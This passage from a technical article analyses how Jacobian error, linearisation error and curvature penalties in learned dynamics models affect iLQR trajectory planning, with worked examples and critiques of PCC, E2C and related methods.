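A ripple like this can stall iLQR. In the earlier worked example, the model was $\tfrac12x^2+u$, with action Jacobian $B=1$. If the learned model also contains the term $0.001\sin(1000u)$, then $B=1+\cos(1000u)$, which is 2 at $u=0$ and 0 at $u=0.00314$. Suppose the nominal actions are 0 and then 0.00314. Because $B=0$ at the second action, that action appears to have no effect on the final state, and the backward pass changes it by only −0.003. The correct Jacobian would give a change of about −1. The ripple would barely affect a sampling-based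 planner, since it changes the predicted cost of this plan by less than 0.01.

### When small prediction error does limit the Jacobian error

The ripple has a second derivative of up to 1,000. Without such high curvature, a small error could not have such a steep slope. Let $g=\hat f-f$ be the model's prediction error as a function of the state. The Landau–Kolmogorov inequality for functions on the real line gives

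$$\max|g'|\le\sqrt{2\,\max|g|\,\max|g''|}.$$

To prove this, let $\varepsilon=\max|g|$ and $C=\max|g''|$, and suppose that $g$ has slope $s>0$ at some point. The slope changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance, so it stays positive for at least $s/C$ on either side. Over that stretch, $g$ rises by at least $s^2/C$. But $g$ lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so it cannot rise by more than $2\varepsilon$. Therefore $s^2\le2\varepsilon C$. The same argument applies to negative slopes.

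If the model and the real system each have second derivatives of at most 5, the second derivatives of $g$ are at most 10. If the prediction error is also at most 0.001, the slope error is at most $\sqrt{2\cdot0.001\cdot10}\approx0.14$. In several dimensions, the same argument applies along every straight line through the space of states and actions.

This guarantee is weak because the bound on the slope error scales with the square root of the prediction error, so halving the bound requires cutting the prediction error to a quarter. Reducing the model's curvature, as the curvature penalty is meant to do, also tightens the bound, but the real system's curvature limits how far. In this example, a model with no curvature would still have a bound of 0.1, and it would probably no longer predict to within 0.001.

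The inequality also requires the real system to be smooth. If the real slope jumps from −1 to 1, as it can when a robot's foot touches the ground, a model with a continuous slope must get the slope wrong by at least 1 on one side of the jump, however accurate its predictions are.

The prediction error must also be small everywhere in the neighbourhood, but a test set measures it only at recorded points. If all the data lay at multiples of $\pi/1000$, the rippled model would predict every point perfectly and still have a slope error of exactly 1 at each of them.

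That coincidence is contrived, but a common way of collecting data has the same effect. Suppose that a fixed feedback controller $u=Kx$ produced all the recorded actions. Then the model

$$\hat f(x,u)=f(x,u)+c\,(u-Kx)$$

predicts every recorded transition perfectly, whatever the value of $c$, because the extra term is zero throughout the data. Its derivative with respect to the action is nevertheless off by $c$. The extra term is linear, so it has no curvature, and no amount of smoothing would remove it. The remedy is to vary the actions during data collection, for instance by adding random noise to them.

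### Jacobian errors in trained models

Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained neural networks on the Lorenz system, a chaotic three-variable model of atmospheric convection. One network had an average relative error below 5 per cent on 8,000 test points. They also computed its Lyapunov exponents, the long-run rates at which small differences between states grow or shrink. These rates depend on the product of the Jacobians along a trajectory. The network's growth rate was close to the true value of 0.9, but its fastest rate of shrinkage was far from the true value of −14.5. Its error over all three exponents was 9.7.

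When Park and colleagues added the true Jacobians to the training targets, the error in the exponents fell to 0.012, although the network's predictions were about as accurate as before. Two other network designs improved in the same way, from 10.9 to 0.011 and from 22.2 to 0.05. Lack of data may explain part of the original error. The Lorenz system's states settle close to a thin, nearly two-dimensional set, and data from this set contain little information about motion towards it. But the networks trained without Jacobians still had the wrong long-run statistics even when the training data included states from outside the set.

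For a planner, what matters is how Jacobian errors combine over a rollout. Let $S_t$ be the derivative of the state at step $t$ with respect to the first action, so that $S_1=B_0$ and $S_{t+1}=A_tS_t$. With hats for the learned model's versions, the error obeys

$$\hat S_{t+1}-S_{t+1}=\hat A_t(\hat S_t-S_t)+(\hat A_t-A_t)S_t.$$

The first term carries the old error forward, and the second adds a new one. If the true $A$ is 1 at every step and the model's is 1.05, the model's derivative is 48 per cent too large after 8 steps and almost five times its true value after 32. Drift adds further error, because the planner evaluates $\hat A_t$ at the predicted state, which may be far from the real one by then.

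Chen, who derives a more general version of this formula, compared the humanoid model's derivatives with those of the simulator. The correlation was 0.95 to 0.98 over one step and 0.80 to 0.89 over eight steps, but low over 32. The short-horizon figures are good for a robot with 29 motorised joints. It probably helped that training continually added data from states the current policy visits, and that the model predicts only changes in velocity and calculates most of the change in position from them, as a physics simulator does.

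Cheng and colleagues found that the network's gradients in Neural-iLQR were too noisy, so they smoothed the network with a Gaussian filter. They ignored its second derivatives, which were even noisier. A wider filter made the planned actions smoother, but a very wide one removed sudden changes that the task required. Agrawal and colleagues suspect a similar problem in world models, and attribute some of the instability of gradient-based planning to a training objective that does not encourage smooth gradients.

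Jacobian error can matter even to a planner that computes no derivatives. *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (Rochkoulets, De Jonghe and Ishteva, 2026) compares ways of initialising a small network from 50 transitions and their true Jacobians, including Sobolev training and the paper's own method. Sobolev training fits values and derivatives together by gradient descent, while the paper's method calculates the network's weights and activation functions by factorising the table of Jacobians. On the cart-pole, Sobolev training gave lower one-step prediction error but higher Jacobian error than the factorisation.

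Rochkoulets and colleagues then planned by random shooting, which draws 1,000 random action sequences and keeps the best. From the third episode on, planning with the network that had the lower Jacobian error performed nearly as well as planning with the true dynamics, while the others performed much worse. A plausible reason is that a planner compares plans, and the predicted difference between two similar plans is roughly the Jacobian times the difference in their actions. The evidence is at best suggestive, because the two networks also had different activation functions and continued training after every episode. On the acrobot, a two-link pendulum, all the methods performed alike even though the factorisation had the lowest errors.

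True Jacobians are available only from a differentiable simulator or known equations. In *Learning to evolve by matching velocities*, Farenga and Manzoni (2026) reduce the Jacobian error without using true Jacobians. They draw a straight line between consecutive recorded states, pick random points along it, and train the network to output the line's velocity at each point. Ordinary one-step training constrains the network only at the recorded states. The extra points also constrain how its output changes between those states, which constrains part of the Jacobian. In their tests, the Jacobian error fell along with the prediction error. But the constraint applies only in the direction of the recorded motion, and the systems they study have no actions. A planner also needs to predict what happens when the state leaves the recorded path or the action changes.

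### The linearisation error

Even a model with a perfect Jacobian has linearisation error, because a straight line cannot follow a curve for long. Let $M$ be the largest second derivative of the learned model between the nominal point $\bar x$ and a new point at distance $r$. Taylor's theorem gives

$$\bigl|\hat f(\bar x+r)-\hat f(\bar x)-\hat f'(\bar x)\,r\bigr|\le\frac M2r^2.$$

Suppose $\hat f(x)=\sin x$ is linearised at $\pi/4$. For a step of 0.1, the linear approximation gives 0.7778 and the sine is 0.7742, an error of about 0.0037. For a step of 1, the approximation gives 1.41, above the sine's maximum of 1, and the error is 0.44. The second derivative of the sine is at most 1 in absolute value, so the error is at most half the square of the step, which is 0.005 for the first step and 0.5 for the second. Making the step ten times as long makes the error about 120 times as large.

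The real system does not appear in this bound, so the planner could in principle calculate the error exactly. For the earlier ripple, $M$ is about 1,000, and the bound stays below 0.005 only for steps up to about 0.003. High curvature can thus make both errors large. It allows a small prediction error to have steep slopes, which can make the Jacobian error large, and it bends the model away from its tangent, which can make the linearisation error large.

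### Line search and damping

iLQR has two safeguards against steps that are too long for its approximation. One is the line search over the step fraction $\alpha$. In the version of Tassa and colleagues, the planner first computes how much the cost should fall according to the quadratic approximation:

$$\Delta(\alpha)=-\alpha\sum_tk_t^\top Q_{u,t}-\frac{\alpha^2}2\sum_tk_t^\top Q_{uu,t}\,k_t.$$

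It accepts the step if the actual cost reduction in the rollout, divided by $\Delta(\alpha)$, is above a small positive threshold. This ratio was 0.94 in the worked example. *Iterative Linear Quadratic Regulator With Variational Equation-Based Discretization* (2024) uses a simpler rule, which tries five values of $\alpha$ from 1 down to 1/16 and keeps the one with the lowest cost.

Shrinking the step works because the linearisation error falls with the square of the step, while the expected improvement falls only in proportion to it. A small enough step will therefore lower the cost predicted by the learned model, unless the plan is already at a stationary point.

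The other safeguard is damping, which adds $\mu I$ to $Q_{uu}$. This is equivalent to adding a penalty of $\tfrac12\mu\lVert\delta u\rVert^2$ on changes to the actions. In the worked example, damping with $\mu=2$ halves the change to the second action, from −1 to −0.5. When the costs are quadratic, *Iterative Linearized Control* (2019) identifies the damped update with a regularised Gauss–Newton step, a standard method for nonlinear least-squares problems.

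Tassa and colleagues point out that plain damping penalises the same change of action equally at every moment, even though its effect can be large at one moment and small at another. They therefore penalise deviations of the state, by replacing $V'_{xx}$ with $V'_{xx}+\mu I$ in the formulas for $Q_{uu}$ and $Q_{ux}$. Heavy plain damping drives the feedback gain to zero, whereas heavy state damping makes the feedback pull the new trajectory back to the old one. In the worked example, where $A=2$ and $B=1$, the gain under state damping approaches −2, which cancels any deviation within one step. Their planner raises $\mu$ whenever $Q_{uu}$ is not positive definite and lowers it after each successful backward pass.

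Neither safeguard can measure the Jacobian error, because every rollout in the line search uses $\hat f$. Suppose the real system in the worked example responds to actions in the opposite direction, so that $f(x,u)=\tfrac12x^2-u$. iLQR computes the same plan, and the line search gives the same ratio of 0.94. Executing the plan open loop on the real system raises the cost from 2 to 7.8.

Smaller steps do not help here either. Halving the step halves both the expected gain and the error from a wrong slope, so their ratio stays the same. Damping limits how far the plan moves in one iteration, but many short steps in a wrong direction can still move it far.

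The line search can catch a wrong Jacobian if the slope is wrong only over a very short distance. With the ripple, a rollout over a longer step uses the model's accurate predictions, so the cost falls by less than the misleading tangent implies. The planner may then reject the step, but it still has no better direction to try. When the slope is wrong over a wide region, as with data from a single feedback controller, the rollout matches the tangent and the line search accepts the step.

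### Rollouts on the real system

A planner can expose model error only by comparing its plan with what the real system does. Iterative learning control, which engineers have used on industrial robots, chemical reactors and quadcopters, executes each candidate plan on the real system and uses the model only to calculate the next correction. Neural-iLQR's forward pass works the same way. In *On the Effectiveness of Iterative Learning Control*, Vemula, Sun and colleagues (2021) asked how much better this approach is than planning entirely in a wrong model.

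In the earlier example, where the real system applies only four fifths of each action, the plan that is best under the learned model has a cost of 0.584 on the real system. Iterative learning control with the same model converges to a plan with a cost of 0.578, and the best possible cost is 0.573. Using real rollouts therefore removes about half of the excess cost. The other half remains because the corrections still use $B=1$, when the true value is 0.8.

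Vemula and colleagues prove worst-case bounds for linear systems with quadratic costs, in terms of the errors $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$ in the two parts of the Jacobian. For planning in the model, the bound on each step's contribution to the error in $V_{xx}$ has linear and squared terms in $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$. For iterative learning control, the linear terms are half as large and the squared terms disappear. The two approaches therefore perform similarly when the model is nearly right, and the advantage of real rollouts grows with the error. Experiments on a linear system, a pendulum with the wrong mass and a simulated quadrotor in wind agreed with this.

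The proof relies on an assumption about the model's Jacobian. With one state variable and one action, this requires the model to predict the correct sign for the action's effect. If the sign is wrong, each correction moves the plan in the wrong direction, and real rollouts can at best show that the cost has increased.

*First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation* (2025) similarly trains a policy on trajectories from a high-fidelity simulator and uses a learned model only for the derivatives along them. The model's prediction errors therefore don't accumulate over a rollout, and its derivatives are evaluated at states the system actually reaches, but its Jacobian can still be wrong there.

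### Estimating the Jacobian from perturbed rollouts

Pfrommer, Simchowitz and colleagues (2023), in *The Power of Learned Locally Linear Models for Nonlinear Policy Optimization*, also take the derivatives from the real system. They disturb the actions slightly, observe how the trajectory responds, and fit linear models that hold only near the current plan, without ever training a network to represent the dynamics.

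Their algorithm maintains an action sequence and a set of feedback gains. It first executes this policy $N$ times from the same initial state and averages the measurements to estimate the nominal trajectory $\bar x$. It then executes the policy $N$ more times, adding a random perturbation $w_k$ of $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ to each component of each action. The effect of the action at step $k$ on the state at a later step $j$ is estimated by

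$$\hat\Psi_{j,k}=\frac1{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^N\bigl(x_j^{(i)}-\bar x_j\bigr)\bigl(w_k^{(i)}\bigr)^\top.$$

If a perturbation of $+0.1$ moves a later state by $+0.08$ and one of $-0.1$ moves it by $-0.08$, the estimate is 0.8. The perturbations at other steps are independent and average out, so a single batch of rollouts yields the estimates for all pairs of steps. With the time step absorbed into the running cost, the slope of the total cost with respect to action $k$ is then

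$$\hat\nabla_k=\hat\Psi_{T,k}^\top\Phi_x+\ell_{u,k}+\sum_{j=k+1}^{T-1}\hat\Psi_{j,k}^\top\bigl(\ell_{x,j}+K_j^\top\ell_{u,j}\bigr).$$

The algorithm moves the actions a small distance against this slope, then repeats the estimation around the new trajectory to obtain new gains. The matrix $B_k$ describes how an action affects the next state. To find $A_k$, the algorithm compares how a series of earlier actions moves the state at step $k$ and at step $k+1$. The matrix that maps the first set of movements to the second is $A_k+B_kK_k$, so the algorithm subtracts $B_kK_k$ to get $A_k$. A backward recursion like the one in iLQR then turns these matrices into gains. After the last iteration, the algorithm returns the policy with the smallest estimated slope.

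The perturbations must be large enough that measurement noise doesn't hide their effect, but small enough that the system stays in the region where it is nearly linear. With the paper's choice of $\sigma$, the estimation error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rollouts $N$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many rollouts.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm reaches a policy at which the slope of the real cost is close to zero. The resulting plan is also nearly optimal for the real system's linearisation around it, so iLQR with the true Jacobians could barely improve it. This guarantee is only local, as are iLQR's improvements. The number of rollouts grows only polynomially with the horizon and the required accuracy. This polynomial growth requires the feedback gains, because without feedback the effect of a small perturbation can grow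 exponentially over the horizon in an unstable system.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The dynamics and costs have bounded first and second derivatives, and the running cost is strongly convex.
- States and actions stay within a bounded region.
- Feedback can stabilise the linearised system around every trajectory in that region.
- Within a fixed time window, the actions can push the linearised state in every direction. The constants in the theorem may grow exponentially with the length of this window.
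- Every rollout starts from the same state, and the only randomness is measurement noise.

The required number of rollouts, $N$, can also be very large. With noisy measurements, the minimum $N$ set by one of the conditions grows with the eighth power of the inverse time step, so halving the time step multiplies that minimum by 256.

Pfrommer and colleagues compared their algorithm with iLQR on a neural network in noiseless simulations of two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and steering a planar quadrotor to a target, with replanning during execution. They trained the network on either random states and actions or near-optimal trajectories with added noise. In a further variant, they also trained it on the true Jacobians, which a real application would not have.

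The ordinary networks reached very low prediction errors on held-out data of the same kind, but iLQR's results with them barely improved as the data grew. When the network was trained on near-optimal trajectories with true Jacobians, iLQR did very well with little data. The two networks trained on near-optimal trajectories differed only in their training targets, so poor derivatives were probably a major limit on the ordinary one. But true Jacobians also add information: for the pendulum, each transition supplies two numbers without them and eight with them. Adding the Jacobians helped far less with random data, so accurate derivatives are of limited use if they are accurate in the wrong places.

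On the pendulum, the perturbation method did better than every network except the one trained on near-optimal trajectories with true Jacobians, but on the quadrotor the networks did better. Pfrommer and colleagues suspect this is because a network learns from all the data at once, whereas their algorithm fits new linear models at every iteration and discards the earlier rollouts.

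## The curvature penalty and the bound behind it

Pfrommer and colleagues fit new linear models around every plan. The alternative is to train a single model whose first-order approximations are good enough wherever iLQR plans. This is easier with images than with a fixed set of state variables, because training also determines the latent space. Suppose a system obeys $x_{t+1}=x_t^2e^{u_t}$, with $x$ positive. The coordinate $z=\log x$ keeps all the information in $x$ and makes the system exactly linear, with $z_{t+1}=2z_t+u_t$.

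Levine and colleagues look for coordinates of this kind with a method they call prediction, consistency, curvature (PCC), which trains the encoder and the dynamics together and penalises whatever curvature remains. Two earlier methods instead used a linear form for the latent dynamics.

### Linear form in Embed to Control and RCE

Watter, Springenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Embed to Control*, set out to plan from raw images with algorithms such as iLQR. They wanted latent dynamics that a planner could linearise for every allowed action, and they doubted that an ordinary network would turn out that way. In their method, E2C, a network therefore reads the current latent state and outputs two matrices and an offset, which give the prediction

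$$z_{t+1}=\tilde A(z_t)\,z_t+\tilde B(z_t)\,u_t+o(z_t).$$

"Embed to Control" compares its model, E2C, with a version that uses the same matrices everywhere and with an ordinary nonlinear network that the planner linearises. In the planar task, an agent moves past six obstacles. In the pendulum task, it swings a pendulum up and balances it.

| Latent dynamics | Planar success | Planar cost | Pendulum success | Pendulum cost |
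|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear network | 97% | 42.3 | 63% | 37.4 |
| Same matrices everywhere | 100% | 27.3 | 0% | 125.1 |
| E2C | 100% | 25.1 | 90% | 15.4 |
| True state and dynamics | – | 20.2 | – | 9.8 |

On the pendulum, the nonlinear network predicted the next image slightly better than E2C but led to worse plans. Watter and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear network's dynamics were not close enough to linear for large actions. The evidence is weak because they did not report how much the results varied between training runs.

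E2C's linear form restricts the dynamics less than it seems to. Any function $g(z)$ fits the form, with both matrices zero and $o(z)=g(z)$. Nor does $\tilde A$ have to be the model's slope. The function $z^2$ fits with $\tilde A(z)=z$ and no offset, but its slope is $2z$, so a planner that used $\tilde A$ as the Jacobian would work with half the correct value. For a single latent variable, the derivative is

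$$\frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial z_t}=\tilde A+\frac{d\tilde A}{dz}z_t+\frac{d\tilde B}{dz}u_t+\frac{do}{dz},$$

and nothing in E2C's loss keeps the last three terms small. Only the action enters linearly. For a fixed latent state, $\tilde B$ is the true derivative with respect to the action, but it can still change abruptly from one state to the next.

In *Robust Locally-Linear Controllable Embedding*, Banijamali, Shu and colleagues (2017) proposed RCE, a successor to E2C. They mainly objected that E2C's training objective is not a bound on the likelihood of the recorded sequence, and that E2C infers the current latent state without using the next image, which is informative when the system is noisy. RCE corrects both problems. It also separates the state from the point of linearisation. It draws two samples, $z$ and $\bar z$, from the encoder's output distribution, computes the matrices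 at $\bar z$ and applies them to $z$.

This penalises a wrong slope. If $\tilde A$ is off by 0.5 and the samples are 0.1 apart, the prediction is off by 0.05. But training also determines how far apart the samples are, and the penalty disappears as they move together. RCE's clearest gains were in noisy systems. In the planar task, both RCE and E2C always succeeded without noise, but under the strongest noise RCE succeeded in 85 per cent of 20 runs, compared with 45 per cent for E2C.

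Levine and colleagues object that the matrices in E2C and RCE are not the Jacobians of the dynamics, so neither method controls curvature explicitly. Both methods also build linearity into the prediction objective, so linearity cannot be weighted separately. The objection is stronger against E2C, because RCE's two samples partly constrain the slope.

### The three losses

PCC uses an ordinary nonlinear network for the latent dynamics and encourages linearity through the loss. The loss is derived from a bound on how much worse a plan found by iLQR in the latent space can be than the best plan for the real system. In the derivation, this shortfall comes from three gaps.

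| Loss | What it compares | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The recorded next image and the model's decoded prediction | Model error, in images |
| Consistency | The encoding of the recorded next image and the predicted latent state | Model error, in the latent space |
| Curvature | The model's output at a nearby point and its first-order approximation | Linearisation error |

The prediction loss measures how well the model predicts the next image by encoding the current one, applying the dynamics and decoding the result. In the theory, this loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the real distribution of next images and the model's, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only if they are the same. The real distribution is unknown, so training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded next image, which differs from the divergence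 only by a constant.

A small prediction loss limits how much model error can harm planning. Suppose the model's predicted cost is within $e$ of the real cost for every plan, and planning picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. That plan can look better than it is by at most $e$, and the best plan can look worse than it is by at most $e$, so the chosen plan costs at most $2e$ more than the best one. Lemma 1 of the paper derives $e$ from the prediction loss. This $e$ grows with $T^2$, because a wrong prediction at any of the $T$ steps can affect the cost of up to $T$ steps.

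During a rollout, the planner applies the latent dynamics repeatedly without decoding, so good image predictions are not enough. Watter and colleagues point out that the dynamics may reach a latent point that decodes to the right image but that the encoder never produces. The next step then starts from a point the dynamics were not trained on. The consistency loss prevents this by comparing the predicted latent state with the encoding of the recorded image, again by KL divergence. E2C has a similar term, and without it success on the pendulum fell from 90 per cent to zero.

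Lemma 2 uses the consistency loss to bound the difference between planning in the latent space and planning with decoded images. The lemma's version of the loss encodes the model's own predicted image, which is impractical to compute, so Levine and colleagues encode the recorded image instead and show that this adds only a further multiple of the prediction loss. Lemma 3 combines the two gaps into one bound on the effect of model error.

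The likelihoods are also intractable because they require a sum over all latent states that could explain an image, so PCC minimises upper bounds on the losses instead. The bound for the consistency loss contains every term of the bound for the prediction loss except the decoding term. Raising the weight of the consistency loss therefore puts more emphasis on predicting the next latent state and less on predicting the next image.

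### The curvature penalty

To compute the penalty, take a latent state and action from the data and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\delta$ to every component of both. Run the model at the perturbed point. Then estimate the same output by extending the tangent from the original point, and square the difference:

$$R_{\text{curv}}=\mathbb E\,\bigl\lVert \hat f(z+\epsilon_z,u+\epsilon_u)-\hat f(z,u)-A\,\epsilon_z-B\,\epsilon_u\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

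Here $A$ and $B$ are the Jacobians of $\hat f$ at $(z,u)$, and the average runs over the data and the noise.

For the model $\hat f(z)=\tfrac12az^2$, the slope is $az$ and the second derivative is $a$. The output at the perturbed point is

$$\tfrac12a(z+\epsilon)^2=\tfrac12az^2+az\,\epsilon+\tfrac12a\epsilon^2.$$

The tangent accounts for the first two terms, which leaves a gap of $\tfrac12a\epsilon^2$. Its square is $\tfrac14a^2\epsilon^4$, and the average of $\epsilon^4$ is $3\delta^4$, so

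$$R_{\text{curv}}=\tfrac34a^2\delta^4.$$

With $a=2$ and $\delta=0.1$, this is 0.0003. Halving the curvature divides the penalty by 4, while halving $\delta$ divides it by 16.

The penalty also covers interactions between state and action. For $\hat f(z,u)=zu$, where the effect of the action is proportional to the state, the gap is $\epsilon_z\epsilon_u$ and the penalty is $\delta^4$. E2C does not constrain this kind of curvature when $\tilde B$ varies with the latent state.

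Because the noise has a definite size, the penalty works even for models without useful second derivatives. Levine and colleagues built their networks from rectified linear units, which make a function piecewise linear. Its second derivative is zero except at the kinks, where it does not exist, so a penalty on exact second derivatives would always be zero. Suppose the model equals 0 for negative $z$ and $z$ for positive $z$. From $z=0.05$, a perturbation of $-0.1$ crosses the kink. The tangent gives $-0.05$ and the model gives 0, so the penalty is nonzero.

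The penalty targets linearisation error, but it can also indirectly reduce one part of model error, the error in the Jacobian. The fine ripple from the earlier example, $0.001\sin(1000x)$, has an average penalty of about 0.005 at $\delta=0.1$, 17 times the parabola's, because its steep slopes don't predict its value 0.1 away. Removing the ripple would also remove the Jacobian error it causes.

### The practical and amortised versions

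In their experiments, Levine and colleagues compute the Jacobians $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ at the perturbed point $(\bar z,\bar u)=(z+\epsilon_z,u+\epsilon_u)$ and extend the tangent back to the data point:

$$\bigl\lVert \hat f(\bar z,\bar u)-\hat f(z,u)-\bar A\,\epsilon_z-\bar B\,\epsilon_u\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

For the parabola, the gap is $-\tfrac12a\epsilon^2$, so the penalty is the same as before. For other functions, the two versions differ slightly if $\delta$ is small. The practical version is closer to the theory below, in which iLQR linearises at a nominal point and needs the approximation to hold at a better point nearby.

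Either version slows training because the penalty contains the Jacobian, so gradient descent needs second derivatives of the network. The amortised version avoids these by replacing the exact Jacobians in the formula with two extra network outputs, $A_\phi$ and $B_\phi$, which are trained together with the dynamics to make the gap small. In the reported tests, the amortised version shortened training by 6 to 15 per cent.

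The trained outputs approximate the best linear fit over a distance of about $\delta$, which can differ from the slope at the point itself. The two agree for the parabola, but the ripple barely affects the best fit, and its amortised penalty is about 0.000001 instead of 0.005. The amortised version therefore barely discourages fine ripples. This does no harm if the planner takes its slopes from $A_\phi$ and $B_\phi$, but a planner that differentiates $\hat f$ would still get misleading slopes.

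### The bound

Lemma 4 of the paper brings the three losses together. Let $J(U)$ be the expected cost of the action sequence $U$ on the real system, $U^*$ the best sequence, and $U_{\text{iLQR}}$ the one that iLQR finds in the latent space. If the nominal trajectory is close enough to the best latent trajectory, then with probability at least $1-\eta$

$$J(U_{\text{iLQR}})\le J(U^*)+2\lambda\sqrt{3R_{\text{pred}}+2R_{\text{cons}}+R_{\text{curv}}},$$

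$$\lambda=2\sqrt2\,T^2c_{\max}\sqrt{\bar U}\,\max\Bigl(1,\ \tfrac12c_{\text{lip}}\bigl(1+\sqrt{2\ln(2T/\eta)}\bigr)\sqrt{\bar X}\Bigr).$$

The bound implies that iLQR's plan is nearly as good as the best one if all three losses are small. Its constant contains the largest cost of a single step, $c_{\max}$, and the largest change in cost per unit change in the image, $c_{\text{lip}}$. It also contains $\bar U$, the volume of the action space, and $\bar X$, where $1/\bar X$ is the smallest probability with which any possible observation appears in the training set.

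The curvature part of the proof traces how a single linearisation error affects the total cost. Let $(z^*,u^*)$ be the point on the best latent trajectory at some time step. The lemma assumes that the nominal point differs from it by Gaussian noise of scale $\delta$. iLQR linearises at the nominal point, so it slightly mispredicts where $(z^*,u^*)$ leads. $R_{\text{curv}}$ is the average square of this misprediction, so the error is unlikely to exceed a few times $\sqrt{R_{\text{curv}}}$. For a 40-step plan and an overall probability of 95 per cent, the proof multiplies $\sqrt{R_{\text{curv}}}$ by 4.8.

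The misprediction then affects every later cost. If each unit of error in the state changes the cost of a step by at most $c_{\text{lip}}$, it changes the total cost of the remaining $T-t$ steps by at most $(T-t)\,c_{\text{lip}}$. Summed over all time steps, this is about $\tfrac12T^2c_{\text{lip}}$. This limits the gap between iLQR's linear problem and the latent problem, and Lemma 3 bounds the gap between the latent problem and the real system.

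Two steps of this proof do not always hold. The first underestimates how often the square of Gaussian noise takes large values, so for the parabola the linearisation error exceeds the proof's limit about three times as often as the proof allows. The second, a bigger problem, is the claim that an error in the state affects each later step equally, which holds if the latent dynamics do not stretch distances. If they do, the error can grow at every step, as in the earlier bound on rollouts, unless later actions correct it. Balancing an upright pendulum involves unstable dynamics of this kind.

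Cui, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2020), in *Control-Aware Representations for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, replace iLQR with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains a policy together with an estimate of its long-run reward. Their bound has counterparts of the prediction and consistency losses but no curvature term, because soft actor-critic does not linearise the dynamics around a trajectory. They still add the curvature loss to their training objective, arguing that smoother dynamics make the gradient-based policy updates more stable.

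### What the bound assumes

The lemma depends heavily on the assumption that the nominal trajectory is already close to the optimal one. The pendulum model has three latent variables and one action, so with $\delta=0.1$ the nominal trajectory has to pass within roughly 0.2 of the optimal one at every step. In the experiments, iLQR starts from a random action sequence, which will rarely satisfy this condition. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot check the condition without knowing the optimal trajectory. The lemma therefore applies only to the last stage of the search, and it does not guarantee that iLQR will reach that stage rather than get stuck at a poor local solution.

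The data must also cover all states and actions. The proof requires a limit on the worst curvature anywhere, but training measures only the average. If the data consist of 10,000 equally common combinations of observation and action, the worst case is at most 10,000 times the average, and the factors $\bar U$ and $\bar X$ express this. This bound fails in a continuous space, because the curvature can be arbitrarily high in a small enough region and still add almost nothing to the average. The experiments come as close to full coverage as possible by drawing states and actions uniformly from the whole space. This works in a simulator, which can start from any state, but usually not on a physical robot.

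Even if every assumption holds, the constant is too large for the bound to be informative at realistic losses. Suppose the penalty is 0.0003, as for the parabola, the prediction and consistency losses are zero, $\bar U$ is 1, and the maximum in the formula takes its lowest value, also 1. For the planar task, with 40 steps, the bound on the shortfall is then 157 times $c_{\max}$, though no plan's total cost can exceed 41 times $c_{\max}$. For the pendulum task, with 400 steps, the bound is 39 times the highest possible total cost.

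Training does not use the quantities in the lemma either. The theory gives the prediction, consistency and curvature losses weights of 3, 2 and 1, takes the square root of the sum, and optimises the model and the plan jointly. Levine and colleagues instead train the model first, with weights of 1, 7 and 1, and plan afterwards. They chose the 7 by trying four values on the planar task, left the curvature weight untuned, and added two further loss terms. The lemma concerns the decoded cost of the task, but the planner in the experiments minimises a weighted squared distance to the goal's encoding, plus a cost for effort.

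The three losses can still be a good choice. The lemma identifies where a latent-space plan can go wrong and gives a measurable quantity for each place, but experiments are needed to justify the particular weights and to show how large the benefit is.

### The choice of δ

The noise scale $\delta$ sets the distance over which the model should be approximately linear. If $\delta$ is tiny, the penalty constrains only a small region around each data point, which iLQR may leave in a single step. As $\delta$ grows without limit, the penalty requires the dynamics to be linear everywhere. In the lemma, a larger $\delta$ makes the condition on the nominal trajectory easier to satisfy but usually raises the penalty, which loosens the bound.

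The model $\hat f(z)=\sin z$ shows how fast the penalty rises with $\delta$. Averaged over a full period, it is 0.00004 for $\delta=0.1$, 0.29 for $\delta=1$ and 5.4 for $\delta=3$. A distance of 3 is almost half a period, and the tangent approximates the sine poorly that far away. With $\delta$ this large, a model can keep the penalty low only by flattening the wave.

How much this distorts the predictions depends on whether the encoder can adapt. Suppose the coordinates are fixed, the real system is $f(z)=z^2$, and the model is $\tfrac12\hat az^2$, so that the correct value of $\hat a$ is 2. If $z$ follows a standard normal distribution and training minimises the squared prediction error plus the penalty, the result is

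$$\hat a=\frac{2}{1+\delta^4}.$$

For $\delta=0.1$, the model is practically exact, at 1.9998. For $\delta=1$, it has half the correct curvature, and for $\delta=2$ only 6 per cent of it. In these two cases, the penalty reduces linearisation error by creating model error. An encoder may avoid this trade-off by changing coordinates, as the logarithm does in the opening example, but only if the system is nearly linear in some coordinates.

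Levine and colleagues used $\delta=0.1$ for every task without tuning it. With a weight of 1, this makes the penalty mild. In the one-dimensional example, the second derivative would have to reach about 115 before the penalty reached 1. The penalty probably matters mostly where the model bends sharply and in choosing between models that predict equally well.

### The scale of the latent space

A value of 0.1 means little without knowing how large the latent space is, and the units of a latent space are arbitrary. An encoder can multiply all its outputs by $s$ if the decoder divides by $s$ again. In the new coordinate $w=sz$, the dynamics become $s\hat f(w/s)$, and the decoded predictions are the same as before. For the parabola, this gives $\tfrac12(a/s)w^2$, whose penalty is

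$$\frac{3a^2\delta^4}{4s^2}.$$

Doubling the scale of the latent space reduces the penalty from 0.0003 to 0.000075 without making the model easier to linearise. The penalty falls because noise of 0.1 now covers only half the distance it did in the original space. For the latent state, stretching the space by $s$ is much like dividing $\delta$ by $s$.

Rescaling the latent space has the opposite effect on curvature in the actions, because actions have fixed units. If the next state depends on $\tfrac12bu^2$, stretching the latent space by a factor $s$ multiplies the penalty by $s^2$, so shrinking the space tenfold reduces the penalty a hundredfold. The penalty on an interaction such as $zu$ is the same at any scale. Training can therefore lower the penalty by stretching or shrinking the latent space, depending on which kind of curvature dominates.

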